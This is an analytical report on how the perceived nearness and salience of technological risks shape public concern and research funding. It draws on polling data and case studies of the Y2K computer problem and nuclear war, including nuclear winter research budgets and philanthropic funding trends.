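# How perceived imminence and salience shape public concern and research funding for technological risks

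## What imminence, concern and salience mean, and how each is measured

Technological risks are harms that could come from things people build or release, such as faulty software, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, greenhouse gases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Experts often foresee such harms years before they could occur. People who want action on them tend to expect that the public will pay attention once the danger seems near, and that research money will follow that attention. Someone who believes this may decide to wait, because the money should arrive in time.

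Stated in full, the expectation is a chain of separate claims:

1. The hazard comes to seem near.
2. People grow more concerned about it.
3. The issue gains priority over other issues.
4. Money for research follows.
5. The money lasts after attention has moved on.

Any of these steps can fail even when the earlier ones hold. This report tests the chain on five hazards: the Year 2000 computer problem (software that stored years as two digits and might fail when 1999 ended), nuclear war, biological attack, climate change and advanced AI. Each step needs its own measure, because commentators often quote a poll about one step as if it measured another.

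### Perceived imminence

Perceived imminence is how soon people believe a harm will arrive, whatever the true date. Pollsters measure it by asking people when they expect the harm, or whether they expect it by a given date. American pollsters asked some 200 times from 1944 onwards whether people expected the country to fight another world war within a stated number of years, according to *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller, 1979). Expectations rose with crises and troop movements and fell in calm periods, so they followed the news more than any fixed timetable.

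Gallup polls Americans on when they think the effects of climate change will begin. *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that in March 2026, 61% of American adults thought the effects had already begun, 10% expected them within their lifetime, 12% later than that, and 14% never. Only 45% expected global warming to threaten them or their way of life in their lifetime, which shows that people can believe a hazard is already here without expecting it to threaten them personally.

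Nearness also differs from probability, and discounting shows why it could count separately. If a harm that strikes today has a weight of 1, exponential discounting, the standard method in economics, gives a harm t years away a weight of 1/(1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. At 3%, a harm 30 years away weighs about 0.41 and the same harm 2 years away about 0.94. Psychologists often find that hyperbolic discounting describes people's choices better. It uses a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k represents impatience. With k = 0.25, the two weights are about 0.12 and 0.67. Moving the harm from 30 years away to 2 multiplies its weight by 2.3 under exponential discounting and by 5.7 under hyperbolic discounting, though the harm is no larger and no more likely. The parameters are illustrative, not estimates of how anyone weighs a real hazard.

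The two formulas also differ in when the weight grows. Under the exponential formula, it rises by about 6% every two years, however far off the harm is. Under the hyperbolic formula, it rises by about 6% as the harm moves from 30 years away to 28, but by a third as it moves from 4 years to 2. A person who discounts hyperbolically would think little about a distant hazard for decades and then become alarmed quite suddenly. Such a person would even give more weight to a 10% chance of the harm in 2 years (0.067) than to a 50% chance in 30 years (0.059), whereas an exponential discounter would give the 50% chance much more weight.

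### Concern

Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a named risk. Surveys measure it with closed questions, in which the interviewer supplies both the risk and the possible answers. In Gallup's March 2026 survey, 44% of Americans said they worried "a great deal" about global warming or climate change, and another 22% said "a fair amount". For AI, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 38% were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

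The measured level of concern depends a good deal on the answer options. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally both. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with different wordings and finds that fewer people reported a positive view when the pollster offered a middle answer. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, so the conclusion that more Americans are negative than positive is fairly safe. The exact percentages vary with the wording, so they can be compared over time only if the wording has stayed the same.

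### Salience

Salience is how much an issue stands out against others. The usual measure is an open-ended question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, about 1% of Americans named the environment or climate change through the spring and summer of 2026, and 1% or less named "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI.

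Two thirds of Americans worry at least a fair amount about climate change, but about one in a hundred names it or the environment as the country's main problem. Both figures come from the same pollster in the same year.

Part of the gap arises because respondents to a closed question can say they are worried about every hazard the interviewer mentions, whereas in an open question all their worries compete for a place in the answer. In Gallup's March survey, a majority worried at least a fair amount about every environmental issue on the list (UPI, 2026). Fox News (2026) found 66% of voters extremely or very concerned about AI that same month, but nine other worries scored higher, from inflation at 86% to gun violence at 69%.

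The words "this country" and "today" also matter because they steer people away from worldwide and future harms. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, tested this with a survey experiment, in which researchers show randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers. In September 2009, when the American economy was in serious trouble, they asked each of the 906 adults who completed that month's survey of a national panel one of four versions of the question. The table gives the share who named each problem first.

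| Wording of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment | Terrorism | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, country, today | 49% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Most important problem, world, today | 32% | 7% | 6% | 1% |
| Most important problem, world, future | 21% | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| Most serious problem, world, future, if nothing is done to stop it | 10% | 25% | 10% | 2% |

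A telephone survey two months later gave similar figures for global warming or the environment under the two most different wordings, 2% and 21%. In a third experiment, conducted online, changing only "important" to "serious" left the figure at 1%, so the increase came from the place, time and condition in the question. Mentions of nuclear weapons, also a worldwide and future danger, hardly changed. Asking about the future seems to lead people to name more remote hazards, but it doesn't determine which ones they name.

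A score near zero on the traditional question is therefore weak evidence that people do not care about a hazard. In the telephone survey, 76% wanted the federal government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into problems the world would face in the future. The traditional wording is probably still the better guide to the chain's third step, because a legislature divides its time among current problems.

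People can also rank a risk low without being mistaken about the facts. Friedman (2014) points out that most Americans know far more people hurt in traffic than by terrorists, so it is hard to believe that those who would rather spend on counterterrorism have the numbers wrong. He argues that such priorities reflect value judgments about which victims deserve more protection and where government ought to step in. Value judgments could also explain why people give low priority to a hazard they consider both likely and enormous. Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted in May and June 2026, in which 27% said that AI was likely to bring about human extinction but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not put AI in their top two.

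Researchers also measure salience by what sways votes and by what the media cover. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported a Gallup survey from shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, in which the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) measured media coverage by counting *New York Times* stories with the name of an epidemic in the headline or opening paragraphs. It used the same search on the *Congressional Record*, the transcript of debate in the US Congress, to measure legislators' attention. Such counts reflect the attention of editors and politicians, who may take up an issue well before the public does or drop it sooner.

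### Theories of how one step leads to the next

Psychological distance is how remote a thing feels in time, place, likelihood or the kind of people affected. In construal-level theory, the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman hold that the more distant a thing feels, the more abstractly people think about it. *Climate Change From a Distance* applies this claim to global warming. In a 1998 experiment described in *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats*, Liberman and Trope asked people to imagine seven activities either next year or tomorrow. People thought of moving into a new apartment next year as "starting a new life", and of moving tomorrow as packing and boxes. The theory suggests that a hazard becomes more concrete as its date approaches. The idea that this makes it more worrying is a further assumption, and tests of it on climate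 change have had mixed results. According to *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory* (2026), thinking about a thing concretely can also make it feel closer. A vivid scenario might then raise perceived imminence even if nobody's forecast has changed.

The finite pool of worry hypothesis, which the psychologist Elke Weber has applied to climate change, holds that more worry about one risk leaves less for others. If so, people could worry less about a hazard during a recession or a war even as it drew nearer, and its chance of priority would depend on what else was happening. The open question, which asks people to name one main problem, is a poor test of this because when more people name the economy, fewer must name something else, even if they worry about it as much as before. A proper test has to track answers to closed questions about several risks over time.

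The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or symbol that calls attention to a problem, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to something researchers could count. Birkland's "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He says "potential" because many disasters change nothing, though most of the events in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) did change which issues dominated their field. On this account, a sudden event can immediately make a hazard a priority, while a hazard that builds up without one may wait a long time for attention even when experts agree that it is close. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, concluded that COVID-19 did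 not fit the definition because it came on slowly and experts had expected it. It still came to dominate Congress's agenda, so a hazard can become a priority without an event that meets Birkland's definition.

Kingdon's theory describes how a priority becomes a decision through three separate streams: problems competing for attention, policies already worked out, and politics, meaning who governs and what they take the national mood to be. When the three join, a policy window opens, and advocates can push their proposal through. The theory predicts that money follows concern only where a fundable plan is ready and the government is willing, and that it comes in bursts. It has difficulty explaining why many policy areas stay on the agenda for years and hardly change. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains this using Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's "policy monopolies",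 stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who gets a say in it.

The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about what comes after the burst. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described an issue-attention cycle of five stages. At first only experts and advocates recognise the problem. Then a crisis alarms the public, which is enthusiastic about solving it. People come to see what a solution would cost, their interest declines, and the issue passes into "a twilight realm of lesser attention" (Downs, quoted in Cahn). The hazard may be as large as before. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, found that organisational activity peaks during the peak of public concern or just after it, which fits the idea of a brief opening. Funding may not fade along with interest, however. Birkland, unlike Downs, thinks an event can leave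 lasting institutions behind. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which remained in place after news coverage faded.

### Research funding

Research funding is money for studying a hazard or ways to prevent it. It excludes money for repair, such as paying programmers to correct dates in old software; relief, such as rebuilding after a flood; and deployment, such as subsidising wind farms. A government alarmed by a hazard can spend heavily on all three and learn little new. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after a disaster channel more money into existing programmes with no assessment of whether they work.

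Research money comes from three main kinds of funder, and the chain does not apply equally to each. Governments spend the most visibly and answer to voters, so public concern and priority should influence their spending. Philanthropists rely mainly on their own judgment, so a donor convinced by a forecast can fund research on a hazard that almost nobody names in a poll. Companies fund research on the risks of their own products for reasons that include regulation, reputation and the worries of their staff, and they seldom report this spending separately. Judging whether funding lasts requires comparing inflation-adjusted research spending at the height of attention with spending several years later, and checking whether the same funder is still providing it.

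## The Year 2000 computer problem: a danger with a known date

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the simplest of the five cases because anyone who understood the fault could name the date of the harm decades ahead. Spending grew only very late, and public worry fell throughout the final year. If nearness by itself produced concern and money, both should have grown as 2000 approached.

### The fault

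For decades programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1969 became 69. Memory cost roughly a million times as much in 1960 as in the late 1990s, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs long before he chaired the Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that programmers had never imagined their work would last more than a few years. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) quotes the testimony and describes many of the failures that followed.

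Arithmetic with two-digit years works as long as both dates fall in the same century. For a child born in 1995, a program calculates the age in 1999 as 99 − 95 = 4, which is right, but in 2000 it calculates 00 − 95 = −95. Payroll software at Berlin's German Opera made an error of this kind in January 2000. It put such a child's age at 95, and the parents lost their family subsidy. Programs that compared dates had the same problem, since 00 sorts before 88. In the late 1980s the British retailer Marks & Spencer is said to have rejected tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as one in 1900.

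The date of the error was known in advance, but the damage depended on what each system used the year for. A wrong year on a receipt would be harmless, but one in a machine's controls could stop a factory. Nobody had a list of all the places where programmers had used two digits for the year. Embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps, were especially hard to assess. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates and that 4% of those, or about three controllers, had a fault. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), analysts in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, after more testing, they expected 0.001% to fail, a rate at least 2,000 times lower.

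### Early warnings and late money

Specialists saw the problem very early. *The Y2K Computer Bug* (Best, 1999) reports that standards bodies disagreed in the 1960s over whether to write years with two digits or four, and that the US government, then the largest buyer of computers, required two. According to Time magazine, the programmer Bob Bemer, who had argued for four, was ridiculed and retired in 1982. The same article reported that in 1977 Peter de Jager, a new computer operator at IBM, noticed that a banking system asked for only two digits and told his manager, who laughed. In a 2023 documentary, de Jager recalled being told that the failure was 23 years away and that he should relax, which he did.

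In September 1993 de Jager published "Doomsday 2000" in the trade magazine *Computerworld*. He compared the industry to a driver who sees a crash coming too late to avoid it. A few organisations had already begun repairs, including the New York Stock Exchange, which had finished by the end of 1996 after seven years and $30 million. Most organisations had not started. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70% of computing managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15% of senior managers were. In the same survey, 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

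Governments began to get involved in 1996. That year Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study for Congress and urged President Clinton to appoint someone to direct the federal effort. Congress also demanded a cost estimate, which *Getting Federal Computers Ready for 2000*, a report by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), provided in February 1997. The table lists later events alongside yearly federal spending, as reported in the OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999). American fiscal years begin on 1 October of the previous calendar year, and the figure for 2000 is an estimate from December 1999.

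| Fiscal year | Federal spending on Y2K | Share of total | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $65 million | 1% | The budget office begins supervising agencies' work |
| 1997 | $815 million | 10% | The budget office publishes the first cost estimate; Congress's auditors list Y2K as a high risk |
| 1998 | $2,622 million | 31% | Clinton creates a President's Council on Y2K; the Senate creates a special committee |
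| 1999 | $4,130 million | 49% | Agencies draw on $3.35 billion in emergency funds |
| 2000 | $751 million | 9% | The date changes; the council and the committee close |

Four years after de Jager's article, the government had spent about a tenth of its eventual total. It spent about 58% of the total after 1 October 1998, with 15 months or less to go. The early figures are rough because nine of the 24 large agencies had not tracked their Y2K costs separately, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999), testimony by the head of the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress. As agencies kept finding more to fix, their combined cost estimate rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999. They postponed other computing work, including security, to free up staff and money.

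The estimates for the whole economy are much rougher. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, while the consultancy Gartner put it at $150–225 billion. Worldwide estimates run from about $300 billion to $500 billion, but Thomas considers the evidence for them poor. Many organisations had estimated their costs simply by multiplying their lines of code by a dollar or so.

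The cost of the delay is harder to determine. The Australian economist Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that by the time politicians took notice, it was too late to achieve full compliance cheaply. Thomas, however, reports that repair prices fell. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of business code, and people expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers grew scarce. It fell to a few cents because specialist firms built tools that found and corrected dates automatically. Organizations that started late could buy those tools only because others had started early enough to pay for their development.

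Public concern does not seem to have made the government act. Congress had voted the emergency funds by November 1998, and a month later only 39% of Americans told Gallup they had heard "a great deal" about the problem. Auditors and lawyers probably influenced companies more than the public did. By 1997 most British audit firms had warned clients that they might not approve a company's accounts if its critical systems lacked Y2K certification. But the US Commerce Department concluded in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999) that public scrutiny had also raised private spending on repairs.

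In *A precautionary tale*, Phillimore and Davison point out that the corporations and governments that pushed for action on Y2K routinely opposed precautionary policies on environmental dangers such as global warming. One likely reason is that an organisation with faulty software would suffer much of the harm itself and could buy an existing fix.

### Worry fell as the date approached

Gallup (1999) asked Americans the same questions up to five times in the last thirteen months. A dash means Gallup did not ask the question in that survey.

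| | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 | Dec 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard "a great deal" about Y2K | 39% | 56% | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 56% | – | 36% | – | 29% |
| Expected major problems | 34% | 21% | 11% | 12% | 7% |
| Thought banking or accounting systems likely to fail | 63% | 55% | 48% | 38% | 34% |
| Had stockpiled food and water, or planned to | 26% | 39% | 36% | 40% | 42% |

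Awareness rose by more than half while concern nearly halved. The date had not changed, so people most likely revised how much damage they expected. They had reason to, since the share of the federal government's critical systems that were ready rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. Gallup noted in its report on the August survey that the public generally agreed that progress had been made. Some people may also have noticed that 1 January and 9 September 1999, two dates on which commentators had predicted failures, passed quietly. The polls can't show whether concern fell because people trusted the repairs or because they doubted that much had ever needed repair.

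By then, the approach of the date could raise concern only slightly. With the illustrative hyperbolic weights used earlier (k = 0.25), a harm one year away already has a weight of 0.80, and one two weeks away has a weight of 0.99. That increase of about a quarter could not offset the four-fifths fall in the share of people who expected major problems. The series also starts too late to show whether worry rose earlier, as the date went from ten years away to two.

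Stockpiling rose as expectations of major problems fell, though most of the rise came before March 1999. Storing water costs little, so a person who thinks disaster unlikely may still do it. Question wording also affects the results. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000) describes a survey on 28 December 1999 in which 37% thought major disruption from computer errors was likely, far more than the 7% who had expected "major problems" the week before. The downward trend still holds, since Gallup did not change the wording of its repeated questions.

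### Whether the effort was needed

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have disagreed ever since about why. Quiggin, who had published sceptical articles before the date, bases his explanation mainly on countries that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. That November, a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Neither country had serious trouble, and neither did small businesses and schools that had made no preparations. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have waited for systems to break before repairing them, an approach called "fix on failure", and made advance repairs only to critical systems.

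He attributes the overspending to managers' wish to avoid blame. A manager who recommended waiting would gain little from being right and could face a lawsuit after any breakdown, while one who recommended repairing everything was safe because an uneventful New Year would look like success. Lawsuits are a larger threat in English-speaking countries, which could be why the big programmes were concentrated there.

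Thomas had a stake as well, having led the consultancy Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K work. His case rests on faults that engineers found before the date. When a Swedish nuclear utility tested its reactor's computers by setting them forward to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Some failures occurred despite the repairs. From January 2000, a program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and the hospitals told some women at high risk that they needed no further tests.

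The comparison with Italy is also weaker than it looks. Thomas quotes market research that put Italian spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion, or $97 per telephone line, about half the American figure of $195. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, since the Americans had started earlier. Late starters benefited from other people's work, because a supplier that corrected its software corrected it for customers everywhere. Quiggin replies that borrowed solutions could not have helped much if the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that each needed checking, and that if borrowing did work, Australia should have done the same.

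The number of reported failures is a poor guide to how many occurred, because few organisations had any reason to publicise their own. The Senate Special Committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. In Italy, courthouse systems failed in Naples and Venice, and a court system in Bari erased its 1999 data. These incidents show that the fault was real and widespread, but they also give Quiggin some support, since staff dealt with nearly all of them quickly.

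The evidence settles part of the dispute. Some critical systems needed repair, as Quiggin accepts. The worldwide collapse that some writers predicted was never likely, and Thomas accepts that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat. It is still unclear how much of the spending on everything else was worthwhile. No government carried out the study needed to find out, which would have compared full records of failures in similar organisations that repaired their systems and that waited. Australia's official account of its effort, which cost the country an estimated A$12 billion, was 17 pages long and had no cost-benefit analysis.

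Any judgment of the decision also depends on when people could have known better. In Quiggin's view, the evidence for waiting was decisive by mid-1999. If American agencies spent evenly through the fiscal year, they had spent nearly four fifths of the federal money by the end of June, so changing course then would have saved about a fifth of it at most.

When people act on a warning and little goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether the warning was right. The New Year would have been quiet if the repairs had worked or if they had been unnecessary. A British official who spent that night in the Cabinet Office called it "a job well done" in the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*. In the same article, the computer scientist Anthony Finkelstein compared such claims to those of a man selling tiger repellent in a London suburb, whose customers have never met a tiger. Tests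 run before the repairs, such as the Swedish reactor test, are better evidence than anything that happened on the night, because they don't depend on the final outcome. People mainly remember the outcome. YouGov found that 52% of Americans aged 30 and over say Y2K caused no disruption at all, and only 4% say it caused major disruption.

### What lasted

The institutions closed soon after the date passed. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the President's Council shut at the end of March, as Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reported. Organisations kept the newer equipment they had bought and, in many cases, their first proper inventory of their systems. The US Defense Department, for example, had not previously known how many critical systems it had.

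Almost none of the money went to research, even at the peak. Quiggin (2005), in *Mini Y2K on the way*, complained that Australia had spent its A$12 billion with "essentially no proper research done on the issue". The tools for correcting old code were a technical advance, but firms built them to sell repairs, and demand for repairs ended with the deadline. Thomas thought Y2K should have been treated as a near miss that changed how engineers design software, and argued in 2017 that the risk of catastrophic failure was higher than it had been in 1999.

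Some of the repairs only postponed the fault. In a method called windowing, programmers kept two-digit years but had the software read, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Such a program reads 2020 as 1920, and nobody knows how many remain in use. Another date problem arises in 2038. Many Unix-family systems count time in seconds from the start of 1970 and cannot store a count above 2,147,483,647, which they will reach on 19 January 2038. The Senate committee did not expect pervasive problems that year, partly because the publicity around Y2K had made programmers more alert to such dates. The 2038 problem has drawn little public attention so far. It is about eleven years away, and de Jager had not yet written his article eleven years before 2000.

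## Nuclear war: when public fear and research money part ways

Unlike the Y2K bug, nuclear war has no set date, so people have to judge from the news how near it is. In the early 1980s the news was bad. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan at the end of 1979, and the US Senate never ratified the pending SALT II arms control treaty. President Reagan expanded American forces, and some of his officials talked about surviving or even winning a nuclear war. NATO prepared to station new American missiles in Western Europe. Polls collected in *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* show that Americans thought relations with Moscow had worsened since the early 1970s. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

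At the end of that year, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or higher. By 1989 the share was 29%. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports both figures, along with telephone surveys from April and October 1990 in which people with a greater fear that nuclear war was likely were less likely to be saving money. Someone who doubts there will be a future has less reason to save for it, though a pessimistic temperament or a low income could produce the same pattern.

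The nuclear freeze movement turned the fear into a political demand that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 about a million people marched for disarmament in New York. That autumn voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that had them on the ballot, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution. *Public mood*, a 1984 analysis of opinion surveys in *Foreign Affairs*, concluded that Americans no longer believed their country could win or survive a nuclear exchange.

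War seemed near, people were worried, and the issue reached Congress, so the first three steps of the chain held fairly well. But the movement was asking for an agreement between governments, and it had little reason to demand research on a danger its supporters already considered intolerable.

### A test of vividness: *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched, or 62% of those watching television at the time (Overpeck, 2012, *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’*). Many people expected the film to turn the public against the arms race. The broadcast was a good test of whether vivid images make a hazard feel closer and more worrying.

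In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran random nationwide telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening it was broadcast. They found little of the expected shift in attitudes, hence the "unexpected results" in their subtitle. Only a few hours separated the surveys, so little besides the film could have changed opinion between them, but the surveys also could not detect changes that took days of talk and reflection to develop.

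Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, interviewed people at home two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. They asked how prominent nuclear war was in people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They concluded that the film had affected its audience more than press reports of the opinion polls suggested. Repeating the interviews could show how each person's answers changed, but events other than the film could also have affected those answers. Three days after the broadcast, for instance, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe.

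The two findings are compatible if a film can make people think about a danger without changing what they want done about it. Support for a freeze may also have had little room to grow, since polls already showed large majorities in favour. Powell, in a master's thesis on nuclear anxiety in the early 1980s, raises the possibility that the public had reached a saturation point. Steyaert (1985) expected the film to make viewers less inclined to act, because it frightened them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. Steyaert tested 63 undergraduates before and after the broadcast, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

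### Nuclear winter and its research budget

Three weeks before the film, the astronomer Carl Sagan had announced a finding that might have been expected to attract research money. He and four colleagues calculated that some of the sooty smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. It would spread around the globe, absorb sunlight and cool the ground for months. In their main scenario, a war of 5,000 megatons, land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month. They called this a nuclear winter, and it would also affect countries that had not been bombed.

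The calculation was crude because the model treated the planet as either all land or all ocean and had no seasons. It also depended heavily on how much smoke a burning city makes, which scientists knew only roughly. Sunlight reaching the ground falls approximately exponentially with the amount of soot overhead, so if a certain amount of soot lets through 30% of the light, twice as much lets through 9%.

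Nuclear winter research grew out of other scientific work, not public fear. *Wintry Doom* (American Institute of Physics, 2022) recounts that scientists studying volcanic haze, a dust storm on Mars and the asteroid that may have killed the dinosaurs saw that the same methods applied to smoke and dust from a war. Fear probably did help their findings get attention. The scientists announced them with the explicit aim of promoting arms control, and Congress held hearings on them in 1984 and 1985.

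In February 1984 the president's science adviser asked for a plan for nuclear winter research across government agencies. *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, describes what became of it. In the 1985 fiscal year the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation were spending a total of $3.5 million, all taken from other activities. The committee that drafted the plan considered as much as $50 million in new money over several years. For 1986 it offered options ranging from no increase to an extra $10.5 million. The White House settled on an extra $2 million, for a total of $5.5 million, or about $16 million in 2025 prices. The agencies again had to find the money in their existing budgets.

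The difference mattered most for research on fires, the weakest part of the theory. The largest option included $2.5 million more for field studies of fires, on which the agencies had been spending $150,000. Observing one big fire could cost $400,000 to $1 million. Current projects already accounted for $3.5 million, and some scientists told GAO that the remaining $2 million could not support productive research on large fires, though a defence official said such experiments would go ahead. The three agencies said they meant to keep sponsoring research until 1990, but the plan gave no amounts after 1986.

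Four years later, the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Fiscal Year 1991 Program Document* (1990) still listed the programme, under the name "Nuclear Winter", but gave no separate budget for it. It was part of a $24.8 million project on biomedical effects, most of which paid for research on radiation sickness. The agency's main research programme, which included that project, had about $327 million for the 1990 fiscal year. Of that, $120 million was for underground nuclear tests, which the agency used to check whether missiles, satellites and electronics would keep working in a nuclear war. The government was still funding plenty of research on the effects of nuclear weapons, but mainly on how they would affect other weapons.

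Publication counts show more clearly how fast the work shrank. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reviewed the scientific studies that modelled the full sequence from smoke to climate, along with selected policy papers. The count peaked soon after 1983, fell to one or two a year by 1987 and reached zero by 1994. It stayed there until 2007, although nobody had disproved the theory and both countries still had thousands of warheads.

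Scouras and colleagues blame mainly the end of the Cold War, which made a large nuclear war seem improbable. That explains the long silence after 1994 better than it explains the first drop, which came two years before the Berlin Wall fell. Tension was already easing by 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles, but the research also had problems of its own. Better models had predicted a milder cooling than the original apocalyptic winter. Two climate scientists called it a "nuclear fall", which would still be ruinous but was less startling. The Defense Department also rejected the policies that Sagan and others drew from the work, above all deep cuts in arsenals, and officials who disliked those policies had a reason to emphasize the uncertainties. The rise and fall resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle, except that the research budget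 was small even at its peak.

Nuclear winter research revived in 2007 with studies of a war between India and Pakistan. The models showed average global cooling of 1.25°C, lasting for years, and a 10% fall in rain and snow. The first of these studies drew on National Science Foundation grants that were not specifically for nuclear winter. Later money came from a Swiss government task force, a Swedish doctors' group and the American foundation Open Philanthropy. Two US weapons laboratories also modelled the India–Pakistan war, and one, Los Alamos, found no nuclear winter. The dispute is still largely about how much fuel a city contains and whether the fires would merge into a firestorm. Underfunded fire research had left much the same questions unresolved in the 1980s.

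### Fear returns and a large donor leaves

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and made repeated nuclear threats. In a March 2022 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, close to half of Americans said they were very concerned that Russia would target the United States with nuclear weapons, and about three in ten were somewhat concerned. These answers can't be compared directly with Gallup's 1983 results, because Gallup asked how likely a world war was.

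By then one of the field's biggest private donors was withdrawing. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports $460 million in nuclear security grants over three decades, followed by $100 million between 2015 and 2020. The foundation decided at the end of 2020 to stop funding the field and announced this in 2021. It then spent a final $30 million on 52 grants and investments, and kept to its plan to finish in 2023 despite the war.

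*What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, lists yearly totals for all foundations from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a grants database.

| Year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

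Funding fell by two thirds in three years, and most of the fall came before MacArthur made its decision. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because a few large grants can inflate a single year and some donors may not yet have reported their 2021 grants when the forecasters copied the figures. The totals also cover policy analysis, training and unofficial diplomacy, so only part of the money is strictly research funding.

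Toma (2022) estimated that MacArthur's exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year, even with new donors such as Longview Philanthropy. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, announced a two-year, $10.2 million consortium whose first funders include Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. This provides about $5 million a year, which matches the gap Toma estimated but is less than a tenth of the fall in funding between 2018 and 2021. Carnegie has since announced the first awards, including $680,000 for the Atlantic Council to study deterrence and escalation, and a second call for proposals for spring 2026. Founders Pledge, which advises wealthy donors, reports that its programme on global catastrophic risks received $10.8 million in 2025, but that programme also covers risks other than nuclear war.

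Governments have increased their spending on the weapons themselves. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026) reports that the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates worldwide spending at a record $118.8 billion. That is about $13.6 million every hour, which is more than the Carnegie consortium's budget for two years.

Official interest in the effects of nuclear war has revived a little. Congress ordered a new study in the defence act for 2021, which it passed more than a year before the invasion of Ukraine. The National Academies published the study as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). They found major uncertainties at every stage from the explosion to its effects on society, and recommended that US agencies support projects in which several teams run their models on the same scenarios, so that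 scientists can see where the results diverge and why. The agencies now have a fundable plan, as they did in 1985, but the recommendation does not oblige them to fund it.

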